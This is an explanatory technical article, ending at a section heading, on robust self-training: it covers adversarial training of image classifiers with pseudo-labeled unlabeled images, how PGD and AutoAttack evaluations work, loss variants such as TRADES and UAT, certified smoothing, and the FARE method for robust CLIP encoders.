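# Robust self-training: adversarial training on unlabeled images with pseudo-labels

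## Adversarial training and its need for data

Robust self-training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Networks that are very accurate on ordinary photographs can fail on the same photographs after a change too small for a person to notice. The usual defence, adversarial training, only partly solves this problem, and a shortage of training images seems to be one reason. Robust self-training adds images that nobody has to label by hand. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name, and three other groups proposed closely related methods in May and June of the same year.

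### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Most research assumes that the attacker knows the network completely and uses its weights to compute which small change will most increase its error.

An adversarial perturbation is usually kept small by a limit, written epsilon, on how far any single pixel value may move. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the customary limit for small photographs is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value independently by up to 8 levels. This is a limit in the l-infinity norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest single change. Some experiments instead limit the l2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that researchers choose these limits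 so that the true class of the image should stay the same. They also concede that resistance to such perturbations is necessary but far from sufficient, since a real attacker could instead rotate the picture or shift its colours.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit.

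Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or SVHN. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. It has about 73,000 labeled training images and 531,000 extra ones whose labels experimenters can hide to imitate unlabeled data. The networks are mostly Wide ResNets, a standard image architecture with more channels in each layer than the original ResNet. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, a width multiplier of 10, and 36 million parameters.

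### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training in its present form goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In this formula, x is an image, y its true class, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, which grows as the network gives the true class a lower probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation δ within the limit. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, so training looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

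Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within the limit, computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, and moves every value by one fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. Any value that has gone past the limit then returns to it, which is the "projection":

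$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

If a pixel value is 120, the limit is 8/255 and the step α is 2/255, the attacker can set the value anywhere between 112 and 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient there is positive, so a brighter pixel means a higher loss. The first step raises the value to 127. If the gradient is still positive, the second step raises it to 129, which is outside the limit, so the projection sets it back to 128. The value stays there until the gradient changes sign, when a step lowers it to 126. Because only the sign of the gradient matters, a pixel that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it greatly. The attacker updates all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) at once, and recomputes the gradient after each step because the effect of one pixel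 depends on the others.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues ran seven attack steps on every training image, then updated the weights using the perturbed image and its true label. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily. The attack adds computation because each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

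Training against a one-step attack takes less computation, but at this limit it produced networks that overfit to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. A network with too little capacity could end up predicting one class for every input, which is part of why the field settled on Wide ResNets. The best CIFAR-10 network in the paper reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training.

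### Why a PGD score is only an upper bound

A perturbation that fools the network proves that the network is not robust on that image, but PGD can miss perturbations that a better attack might find. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that computing the true value is NP-hard even for very small networks. Methods that prove a lower bound often give one that is far too low.

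*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two weaknesses of PGD that can make the upper bound loose. PGD's step size is fixed, and its results depend heavily on the choice. It also usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient rounds to zero on a computer when the network gives the right class a probability of almost exactly 1. PGD then has no direction to move in. A network can thus look robust merely because its outputs are on a large scale, even though rescaling them would not change any of its decisions.

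AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack is not tuned for each defence, which removes one common way of overstating a defence's robustness.

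Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was more than ten points lower. One defence classified 89.48% of the test images correctly under the first of the four attacks but 0% under the ensemble. Adversarial training did much better, with the model of Mądry and colleagues scoring 44.04% under the ensemble. PGD figures from 2019 and earlier are therefore probably a few points too high for adversarially trained networks, and can be worthless for other kinds of defence.

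AutoAttack has been the common test ever since. The RobustBench leaderboard uses it but excludes models that it can't judge fairly, such as networks with random components or zero gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as the evaluation that most researchers consider the most reliable. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 limit. The most robust had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with a clean accuracy of 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

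### Robust on the training images only

The original model's robust accuracy was only 46% because its robustness did not carry over to new images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reports robust accuracy near 100% on the training images, so the network had enough capacity and the optimisation worked. Clean accuracy largely did carry over, at about 87% on the test set, so the failure to generalise mainly affected accuracy under attack.

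Longer training makes this worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked test performance throughout. Robust accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on the training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. It also appeared on SVHN, on CIFAR-100 and, far more severely, on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Ordinary training of deep networks rarely behaves like this, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can. The effect also depends on the strength of the attack, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*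 (2025) reports that it is much milder at a limit of 2/255.

The simplest way to limit overfitting is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, tracked robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the weights that scored highest. Plain adversarial training with early stopping matched several newer algorithms, which suggests that much of the apparent progress since 2017 had come from stopping at a good time. The newer losses may still help a little, since Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, stopped early in every run and measured an advantage of about one point for one of them. Rice and colleagues also tried common remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, masking out patches of the image and blending pairs of images, but none clearly improved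 on early stopping. The only addition that did was a large set of extra images with machine-made labels.

That result is consistent with a 2018 proof by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In the simple artificial task they constructed, one labeled example is enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows with the dimension of the data. This lower bound holds for every learning algorithm.

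Results from an artificial task may not hold for photographs, and the extra need for data clearly varies between datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training reaches about 90% robust accuracy with only a small gap between training and test images. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to the nearly black-and-white pixels, which a network can clean up by simple thresholding. When they trained on increasingly large subsets of SVHN, however, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. For CIFAR-10, they suggested that 50,000 images may be too few. *Does Order Matter* (2026) still lists robust generalisation as a persistent challenge.

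### Why self-training suits the problem

More labeled images would help, but labeling costs money because people have to look at the pictures. Unlabeled images are nearly free. Semi-supervised learning trains models on both, typically with few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones.

Self-training is one of the oldest techniques in semi-supervised learning. A first classifier, the teacher, trains on the labeled images and then predicts a class for each unlabeled one. A second classifier, the student, trains on all the images and treats these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true. The student therefore also learns the teacher's mistakes. This makes the procedure somewhat circular when the aim is higher clean accuracy, because the student is supposed to correct those mistakes. Self-training also assumes that the unlabeled images come from the same distribution as the labeled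 ones. When they do not, the teacher's confidence may no longer indicate whether its pseudo-labels are correct, as *C-Score* (2026) describes.

The network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified about 13 of every 100 test images without an attack, and about 41 more when PGD perturbed them. These additional errors are failures of stability, which can be checked without labels by comparing the network's predictions before and after perturbation. Clean accuracy does need labels, but the existing ones are enough for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 to produce a classifier that is right on about 96% of clean test images. That classifier has almost no resistance to attack, but it is still very useful as a teacher because it only has to label clean images. Carmon and colleagues reasoned this way, and Uesato and colleagues made a similar argument.

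Robust self-training first trains a non-robust classifier on the labeled images and uses it to assign a pseudo-label to each unlabeled image. It then adversarially trains a second network on both sets.

Uesato and colleagues called their family of methods unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). One variant is almost identical to robust self-training and differs only in the loss function. Both groups took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection of which CIFAR-10 is a small, hand-labeled part. The other two groups simulated unlabeled data by removing labels from existing data sets. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part and used unlabeled images for the stability part. Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial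 Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, used a different theory, in which the attacker shifts the whole data distribution, and gave each unlabeled image class probabilities instead of a single class. Some later work calls the general method semi-supervised adversarial training, including *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025), which credits Carmon and colleagues with introducing it.

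## The training procedure: a standard teacher, then a robust student

Robust self-training starts from n labeled images (x_i, y_i) and a usually much larger number ñ of unlabeled images x̃_i. The teacher and the student both learn by supervised training, because every unlabeled image gets a pseudo-label before the student trains on it. Carmon and colleagues therefore call the procedure a meta-algorithm, since better methods for training accurate or robust classifiers can replace the ones they used.

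### The three steps

The first step is to train the teacher on the labeled images alone:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{teacher}} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{standard}}(\theta, x_i, y_i), \qquad L_{\text{standard}}(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability the network assigns to class y for the image x, and the loss is cross-entropy.

In the second step, the teacher assigns each unlabeled image its most probable class:

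$$\tilde y_i = \arg\max_y \; p_{\hat\theta_{\text{teacher}}}(y \mid \tilde x_i)$$

The teacher assigns the pseudo-labels once, before the student starts training. Each pseudo-label records only the teacher's top class, not its confidence, so the student's training treats confident and uncertain predictions the same way.

The third step trains the student on both sets with a robust loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{student}} = \arg\min_\theta \big[\,S_{\text{labeled}}(\theta) + w\,S_{\text{pseudo}}(\theta)\,\big]$$

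The two sums run over the labeled and the pseudo-labeled images:

$$S_{\text{labeled}}(\theta) = \sum_{i\le n} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, x_i, y_i), \qquad S_{\text{pseudo}}(\theta) = \sum_{j\le\tilde n} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, \tilde x_j, \tilde y_j)$$

The weight w sets how much one pseudo-labeled image counts compared with one labeled image. Carmon and colleagues give two reasons to choose a value below 1: the labeled images may be closer to the task, and their labels are usually more accurate.

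The teacher trains without attacks because adversarial training would make it worse at labeling clean images. Carmon and colleagues' teacher would mislabel about 20,000 of 500,000 unlabeled images if its error rate were the same as on the CIFAR-10 test set, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues would mislabel more than 60,000. Both numbers are probably too low, since images from the web are messier than CIFAR-10. Standard training also takes much less computation because it doesn't generate attacks at each training step.

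The teacher's weakness to attack does little harm, since the student receives only the teacher's labels for clean images. Robustness has to come from the third step. When Carmon and colleagues kept the pseudo-labels but trained the student with the standard loss, PGD attacks reduced its accuracy to 0%. Uesato and colleagues describe the student as a smoothed version of the teacher that makes the same predictions on clean images and keeps them stable near each image.

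The procedure has changed little since then. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* follows the same three steps and calls the teacher the pseudo-labeler.

### The losses

For the robust loss, Carmon and colleagues chose TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2019:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \; + \; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

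The first term is the standard loss on the clean image, and it is the only term that uses the label y. The second is the largest change that an attacker can cause in the network's predicted probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k), which is zero when the two distributions are equal. A larger β puts more weight on stability and less on clean accuracy.

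Uesato and colleagues used different losses for the unlabeled images. With fixed targets (UAT-FT), the loss is ordinary adversarial training on the pseudo-label:

$$L_{\text{FT}}(\theta,\tilde x,\tilde y) = \max_{\|x'-\tilde x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x')$$

With online targets (UAT-OT), it contains no pseudo-label:

$$L_{\text{OT}}(\theta,\tilde x) = \max_{\|x'-\tilde x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

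θ̂ is a copy of the student's current weights that the update treats as constant. The UAT++ loss is L_FT + λL_OT, with λ = 5. All three variants train adversarially on the labeled images with their true labels, and UAT++ also applies the divergence term to those images.

The methods therefore differ in what they ask of the student on the clean and the perturbed version of an unlabeled image:

| Method | Target for the clean image | Target for the perturbed image |
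|---|---|---|
| RST with TRADES | Pseudo-label | Student's current prediction on the clean image |
| UAT-FT | None | Pseudo-label |
| UAT-OT | None | Student's current prediction on the clean image |
| UAT++ | None | Both of these |

Carmon and colleagues' version of RST trains the student both to predict the pseudo-label on the clean image and to keep its prediction on the perturbed image close to its own prediction on the clean one.

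As Carmon and colleagues acknowledge, the two groups' results don't show which loss is better, because the networks, batch sizes and unlabeled images also differed. Gowal and colleagues later compared the losses with the same network and the same 500,000 images. TRADES reached 59.45% robust accuracy under a combination of AutoAttack's PGD variants and MultiTargeted, an attack that tries each wrong class in turn. Plain adversarial training on the pseudo-labels, which is the same as UAT-FT, reached 58.41%. Repeated runs of plain adversarial training varied by about a quarter of a point, so the difference is probably real. Clean accuracy was lower with TRADES, at 88.36% compared with 90.93%.

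The attack used during training also affects the result. Uesato and colleagues' attack maximised a margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class. Gowal and colleagues tested a margin attack in plain adversarial training with pseudo-labels. The network scored 61.53% under a 40-step PGD attack but only 55.18% under the stronger combination of attacks, which suggests that training had partly masked the gradients that weak attacks rely on. With a cross-entropy attack in training, the drop was about half as large.

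### One unlabeled image under each kind of target

Suppose the only classes are "truck" and "car", and an unlabeled picture shows a truck. The teacher labeled it "truck" before the student's training began. Partway through training, the student gives the clean picture a 70% chance of being a truck and 30% of being a car.

Under UAT-FT, the training program looks up the stored label, "truck", and runs ten steps of PGD to make that label as improbable as possible. Suppose the attack lowers its probability to 40%. The loss is then −log 0.4, or about 0.92, and the update changes the weights to make "truck" more probable on the perturbed picture. UAT-FT does not use the student's prediction for the clean picture.

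RST with TRADES uses both predictions. The clean picture contributes −log 0.7, or 0.36, to the loss. The divergence between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) is 0.18, and multiplying it by β = 6 adds 1.10, for a total of 1.46. Most of the loss therefore comes from the difference between the two predictions, even though the student already classifies the clean picture correctly.

UAT-OT has no stored label, so the student's prediction for the clean picture, (0.7, 0.3), becomes the target, and the update moves the perturbed prediction from (0.4, 0.6) towards it. If PGD starts at the clean picture, it has no direction to move in, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. TRADES therefore starts from a slightly perturbed picture. Uesato and colleagues got better results by attacking the student's most probable class, here "truck", as if it were the label.

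The fixed and online targets differ once the student's prediction for the clean picture changes. Suppose that a few thousand steps later the student classifies the truck as a car. The online target becomes "car", and training makes the student more consistently wrong about this picture, but the fixed target is still "truck". If the teacher had mislabeled the picture instead, the fixed target would have stayed wrong throughout training, while the online target could have improved as the student did. Which method works better should therefore depend largely on whether the teacher or the student classifies clean images more accurately.

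### The evidence on fixed and online targets

On CIFAR-10, the teacher's pseudo-labels work much better than online targets. Carmon and colleagues trained an online-target version of their method on the same 550,000 images with the same WRN-28-10, keeping the standard loss on the labeled images and applying only the divergence term to the unlabeled ones. This network reached 56.5% robust accuracy under their tuned PGD attack and 83.2% clean accuracy, compared with 62.5% and 89.7% for RST. The published TRADES model, which used no extra images, scored 55.4% under the same attack, so training with online targets gained very little from the half a million extra images.

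Carmon and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the pseudo-labels are accurate enough to be a good direct training signal, which using online targets discards. The second is that a robust network on CIFAR-10 never becomes very accurate on clean images, so its own predictions are poor training targets.

Uesato and colleagues compared the variants using far fewer labels, 4,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN, and treated up to 32,000 and 60,000 other training images, respectively, as unlabeled. Fixed targets (UAT-FT) and online targets performed about equally when there were few unlabeled images. With many, UAT-FT was clearly better on CIFAR-10, while the two stayed close on SVHN. UAT++ beat both, so they used it in most of their later experiments.

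Online targets still helped a great deal in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, they raised robust accuracy under a 20-step attack by 12.9 points, from 32.5% with the labeled images alone to about 45%, although UAT++ reached 54.1%. On SVHN, UAT-OT gained 16.9 points and came within about 1.5 points of UAT++. Carmon and colleagues may have seen so little benefit because a network with 50,000 labeled images has much less to gain from extra data than one with only 4,000.

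The difference between the datasets fits Carmon and colleagues' second explanation. Digits are easy enough to classify that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy only a little. In their experiments, the SVHN student classified 97.1% of clean test images correctly, slightly more than its teacher. When the student classifies clean images as well as the teacher does, it should matter less which of them supplies the target. These papers don't include a direct test of this.

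### How online targets can collapse

The divergence in UAT-OT compares the same network's predictions on a clean image and a perturbed version of it. Training can lower the divergence by making the perturbed prediction more like the clean one, which is the aim, or by making the clean prediction more like the perturbed one.

Without the constant copy θ̂, gradient descent moves the clean and perturbed predictions toward each other. In the truck example, the gradient raises the raw score for "truck" on the perturbed picture with a strength of 0.30 and lowers it on the clean picture with a strength of 0.26, so the two predictions meet roughly in the middle. Since the attack always moves the perturbed prediction away from the student's preferred class, each such step makes the clean prediction less certain. The end point is a network that gives all ten classes a probability of 10% whatever the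 image. An attacker cannot change this prediction, so the divergence is zero and the training loss looks excellent. True labels prevent this only on the labeled images.

Uesato and colleagues observed this. Their network predicted uniform probabilities for the unlabeled images and had high training accuracy, but its test accuracy was close to random guessing even without an attack. Presumably it had memorised the labeled images and predicted uniform probabilities for all others, including the test images.

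Stopping the gradient through the target prevents the collapse to uniform predictions. With the target computed from θ̂, the update ignores how changing the weights would affect the clean prediction, and only the gradient of 0.30 from the perturbed image remains. Uniform predictions would still give a loss of zero, but training no longer drives the network towards them. Fixed targets on the unlabeled images also prevent the collapse, so RST can use TRADES without stopping any gradient.

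It is less clear how general the problem is. Uesato and colleagues list it among observations that they had not examined carefully and that might be specific to their setup. Carmon and colleagues let the gradient flow through both predictions, and their online-target network did not collapse. They also tried stopping the gradient on a smaller network and saw no effect on final performance. Because they had expected trouble, they tried penalizing uncertain predictions on unlabeled images, but on a WRN-40-2, robust accuracy under their PGD attack fell from 53.6% without the penalty to 43.4% with a weight of 0.6 and 15.4% with a weight of 3.

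### Virtual adversarial training and the strength of the attack

Online targets were in use before this line of work. Virtual adversarial training (VAT), by Miyato and colleagues, penalises changes in a network's predictions on unlabeled images under small perturbations. It aims to raise clean accuracy when labels are scarce, and approximating the worst perturbation in a single iteration is good enough for that purpose. UAT-OT uses VAT's loss but takes ten steps of PGD to find the perturbation.

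The extra steps are needed for robustness. Uesato and colleagues adapted VAT to the l-infinity limit using one gradient step of size epsilon, and this version scored 6.4 points below UAT-OT on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points below it on SVHN.

Zhai and colleagues found a far larger effect. Their method also uses the student's current prediction as the target, but reduces it to a single class:

$$L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x'} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x') \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n} \max_{x'} -\log p_\theta(\hat y_i \mid x'), \qquad \hat y_i = \arg\max_y p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x_i)$$

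In the truck example, the target would be "truck" with probability 1 instead of (0.7, 0.3). With 10,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, the rest of the training set unlabeled, seven attack steps and λ = 0.3, the method raised robust accuracy under 7-step PGD from 37.5% to 42.5%. Adversarial training with all 50,000 labels reached 50.0%. Training with one attack step instead of seven lowered robust accuracy to 2.3% and raised clean accuracy from about 73% to 79%. The weak perturbations improved clean accuracy, as VAT was designed to do, but gave almost no protection against attacks. Robust accuracy probably fell so far because Zhai and colleagues also weakened the attack on the labeled images.

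Zhai and colleagues also report that larger values of λ gave more robustness, but that training had trouble converging when λ was above 0.5. Pseudo-labels from a fully trained teacher may avoid this problem, because they are already accurate when the student's training begins.

### A working recipe

Carmon and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10 became a common starting point:

- **Networks:** a WRN-28-10 for both teacher and student.
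- **Loss:** TRADES with β = 6.
- **Training attack:** 10 PGD steps of size 0.007 (just under 2/255), with a limit of 8/255.
- **Batches:** 128 labeled and 128 pseudo-labeled images.
- **Length:** 39,000 weight updates, which took 28 hours on four Titan Xp GPUs.
- **Optimiser:** stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 and a learning rate that falls from 0.1 along a cosine curve.
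- **Augmentation:** random crops after shifts of up to 4 pixels, and random horizontal flips.

Carmon and colleagues limited the number of updates because the attacks take a lot of computation. They expected longer training to help, but not dramatically. Gowal and colleagues' experiments, which used the same images with plain adversarial training and larger batches, mostly support this. Going through as many images as Carmon and colleagues did gave 57.37% robust accuracy, and doubling that number gave 58.41%. Doubling it again reduced robust accuracy to 56.98%, so training for too long can still hurt even with the extra images.

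Ten attack steps also look like a reasonable choice. In the same series of experiments, robust accuracy was 41.79% with one step, 55.49% with four, 58.41% with ten and 58.87% with sixteen. Going from ten steps to sixteen increases the attack's computation by 60% but improves robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### How the batches set the weight w

The recipe has no explicit value for w, because the composition of the batches determines it. Over 39,000 updates, the student sees about 5 million labeled and 5 million pseudo-labeled images. This means about 100 passes through the 50,000 labeled images, but only 10 through the 500,000 others. Each pseudo-labeled image therefore has a tenth of the influence of a labeled one, which is the same as setting w = 0.1. In general, if a share r of each batch is labeled,

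$$w = \frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{n}{\tilde n}$$

For SVHN, where the unlabeled images all show digits, Carmon and colleagues drew every batch from a single pool, so that w = 1.

Gowal and colleagues varied the ratio on CIFAR-10 and got the best result with three labeled images to every seven pseudo-labeled ones, which gave 0.95 points more robust accuracy than equal shares. The formula gives a w of about 0.23 for this ratio. Robust accuracy gradually fell as they increased the labeled share beyond one half, until it matched that of a network trained without extra data.

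With a million images from the same source, the best ratio was again 3:7, which gained 1.32 points over equal shares. Here w is about 0.12, half its previous value. Because the best batch ratio stayed the same while the best weight per image changed, the ratio is the more convenient setting to reuse on a new dataset.

Uesato and colleagues arrived at a similar weight in a different way. In their large experiments, they used batches of 512 labeled and 4,096 unlabeled images and divided the loss of each unlabeled image by eight. With 200,000 unlabeled images, this amounts to w = 0.25. They reasoned that wrong labels do little harm but images from a different distribution are harmful, so training should focus on the labeled set. They also passed labeled and unlabeled images through the network separately, which helped slightly. Wide ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's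 values using the average and spread of the current batch, so unusual images can distort those statistics for the rest of the batch.

*Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* uses a parameter γ for the balance between labeled and pseudo-labeled images. When γ is 1, only the labeled images are used, and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

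### Training with noise for a guarantee

Since a PGD score is only an upper bound, Carmon and colleagues also built a second version of RST whose robustness they could certify, meaning that no perturbation within a given l2 distance can change the prediction. It replaces the attack in the TRADES loss with random noise η:

$$L_{\text{noise}}(\theta,x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\eta)\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\,\sigma^2 I)$$

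The noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This is about 64 of the original 255 levels, far more than the 8 that the usual attacker may use. The rest of the procedure stays the same, including the teacher, the pseudo-labels and β = 6.

The guarantee applies to a "smoothed" classifier built from the student. It adds noise to the image many times, lets the student classify each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class:

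$$g_\theta(x) = \arg\max_y \; \mathbb{P}_{\eta}\big(f_\theta(x+\eta)=y\big)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if at least a share p of all noisy copies get the same class, with p above one half, no perturbation of l2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot remove a large majority. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation within an l-infinity limit of 2/255 has an l2 length of at most 0.435. With σ = 0.25, certifying that distance requires the same class on about 96% of the noisy copies.

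Nobody can compute the share p exactly, so Carmon and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 noisy copies of each test image, allowing a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. This made certification slow, taking 19 hours on two GPUs. Training takes less compute than with PGD because drawing noise needs no gradients. They ran four times as many updates as in the adversarial version and still used less GPU time, 40 hours on two GPUs.

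### Soft and selective labels

Other methods change the labels the student receives. Najafi and colleagues give each unlabeled image class probabilities that depend on the adversarial loss. Their algorithm combines training against a shifted data distribution with expectation-maximisation, a classical method that alternates between estimating missing information (here the labels) and refitting the model. They proved a convergence rate for it, which the other methods lack.

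Gowal and colleagues tested a simple form of soft labels, which seem a natural way to guard against a teacher's mistakes. They took a small part of the probability away from each pseudo-label and spread it evenly over the classes. All five amounts they tried, from 1% to 20%, gave slightly lower robust accuracy than leaving the pseudo-labels alone. However, this method treats every image alike, while Najafi and colleagues' probabilities differ from image to image.

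*Adversarial self-training for robustness and generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses only the student's confident predictions as pseudo-labels. When the network makes a confident prediction on a randomly augmented image, the method trains it to give the same label to an adversarially perturbed version of the image. The target is online and hard, as in Zhai and colleagues' method, but requiring confidence should exclude many of the unreliable predictions that a half-trained network would otherwise reinforce. Li and colleagues add this training objective as an extra term to existing adversarial training methods. They report that it improves the robustness of a wide range of these methods, including against larger perturbations and attacks not used in training.

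### A frozen encoder as the teacher

Related methods for vision-language models don't use classes. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has an image encoder and a text encoder that turn pictures and sentences into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. It classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of sentences such as "A photo of a truck" and picking the closest. Larger systems such as LLaVA pass the image embeddings to a language model, which can then describe the picture or answer questions about it. CLIP's image encoder is as easy to fool as an ordinary classifier, and systems built on it have the same weakness.

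Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a label-free remedy called FARE. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, and fine-tune a second copy, φ, with the loss

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

As in UAT-FT, a non-robust network's output on the clean image is the fixed target for the perturbed image. Here, though, the target is an embedding instead of a class, and the student starts as a copy of the teacher. No labeled images are necessary, since the original encoder already produces the embeddings the student should have for clean images. Collapse to a constant output, a risk with online targets, is not a solution here either, because that output would be far from most of the frozen embeddings.

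The main alternative at the time was TeCoA, which trains CLIP's image encoder adversarially on the labels of ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues point out two drawbacks. TeCoA only considers the text embeddings of the ImageNet classes, so it can distort the encoder for everything else. It also compares embeddings only by their direction, so their lengths can drift, and systems such as LLaVA use the lengths too. FARE preserves both. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if the new embedding of an image stays close to the old one, its similarity to any sentence can change only a little:

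$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{orig}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right)\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2$$

Here ψ(t) is the embedding of a sentence t. Other systems can therefore swap in the robust encoder without any retraining.

FARE used 10 PGD steps and two passes through ImageNet without its labels, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues then tested LLaVA on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. With the original encoder, its average score fell from 76.2 on clean images to 1.0 under an attack with a limit of 4/255. With encoders trained at that limit, LLaVA scored 55.2 on clean images and 24.0 under attack using TeCoA, and 65.0 and 26.3 using FARE. FARE's advantage was larger on clean images. In OpenFlamingo, a similar system, TeCoA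 scored higher under the 4/255 attack when the encoders were trained at the smaller limit of 2/255, with 13.3 to FARE's 11.9.

Later work has treated FARE as the standard label-free method, but much of it reintroduces text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits FARE with reducing TeCoA's overfitting, but proposes guiding the fine-tuning with better text than class names. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that adversarial images made with the usual similarity measure are weak training material because they may no longer fool CLIP when it is given richer descriptions. Its method makes adversarial images against the richer descriptions instead, and improved robustness across 16 datasets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses FARE as its only label-free baseline, alongside three that need class labels. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language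 Models* (2026) combines encoders trained with both kinds of loss by aligning their embeddings. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP also needs a robust text encoder, because attackers can change the words too and FARE does not address this.

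## Why unlabeled data can be enough: the Gaussian model

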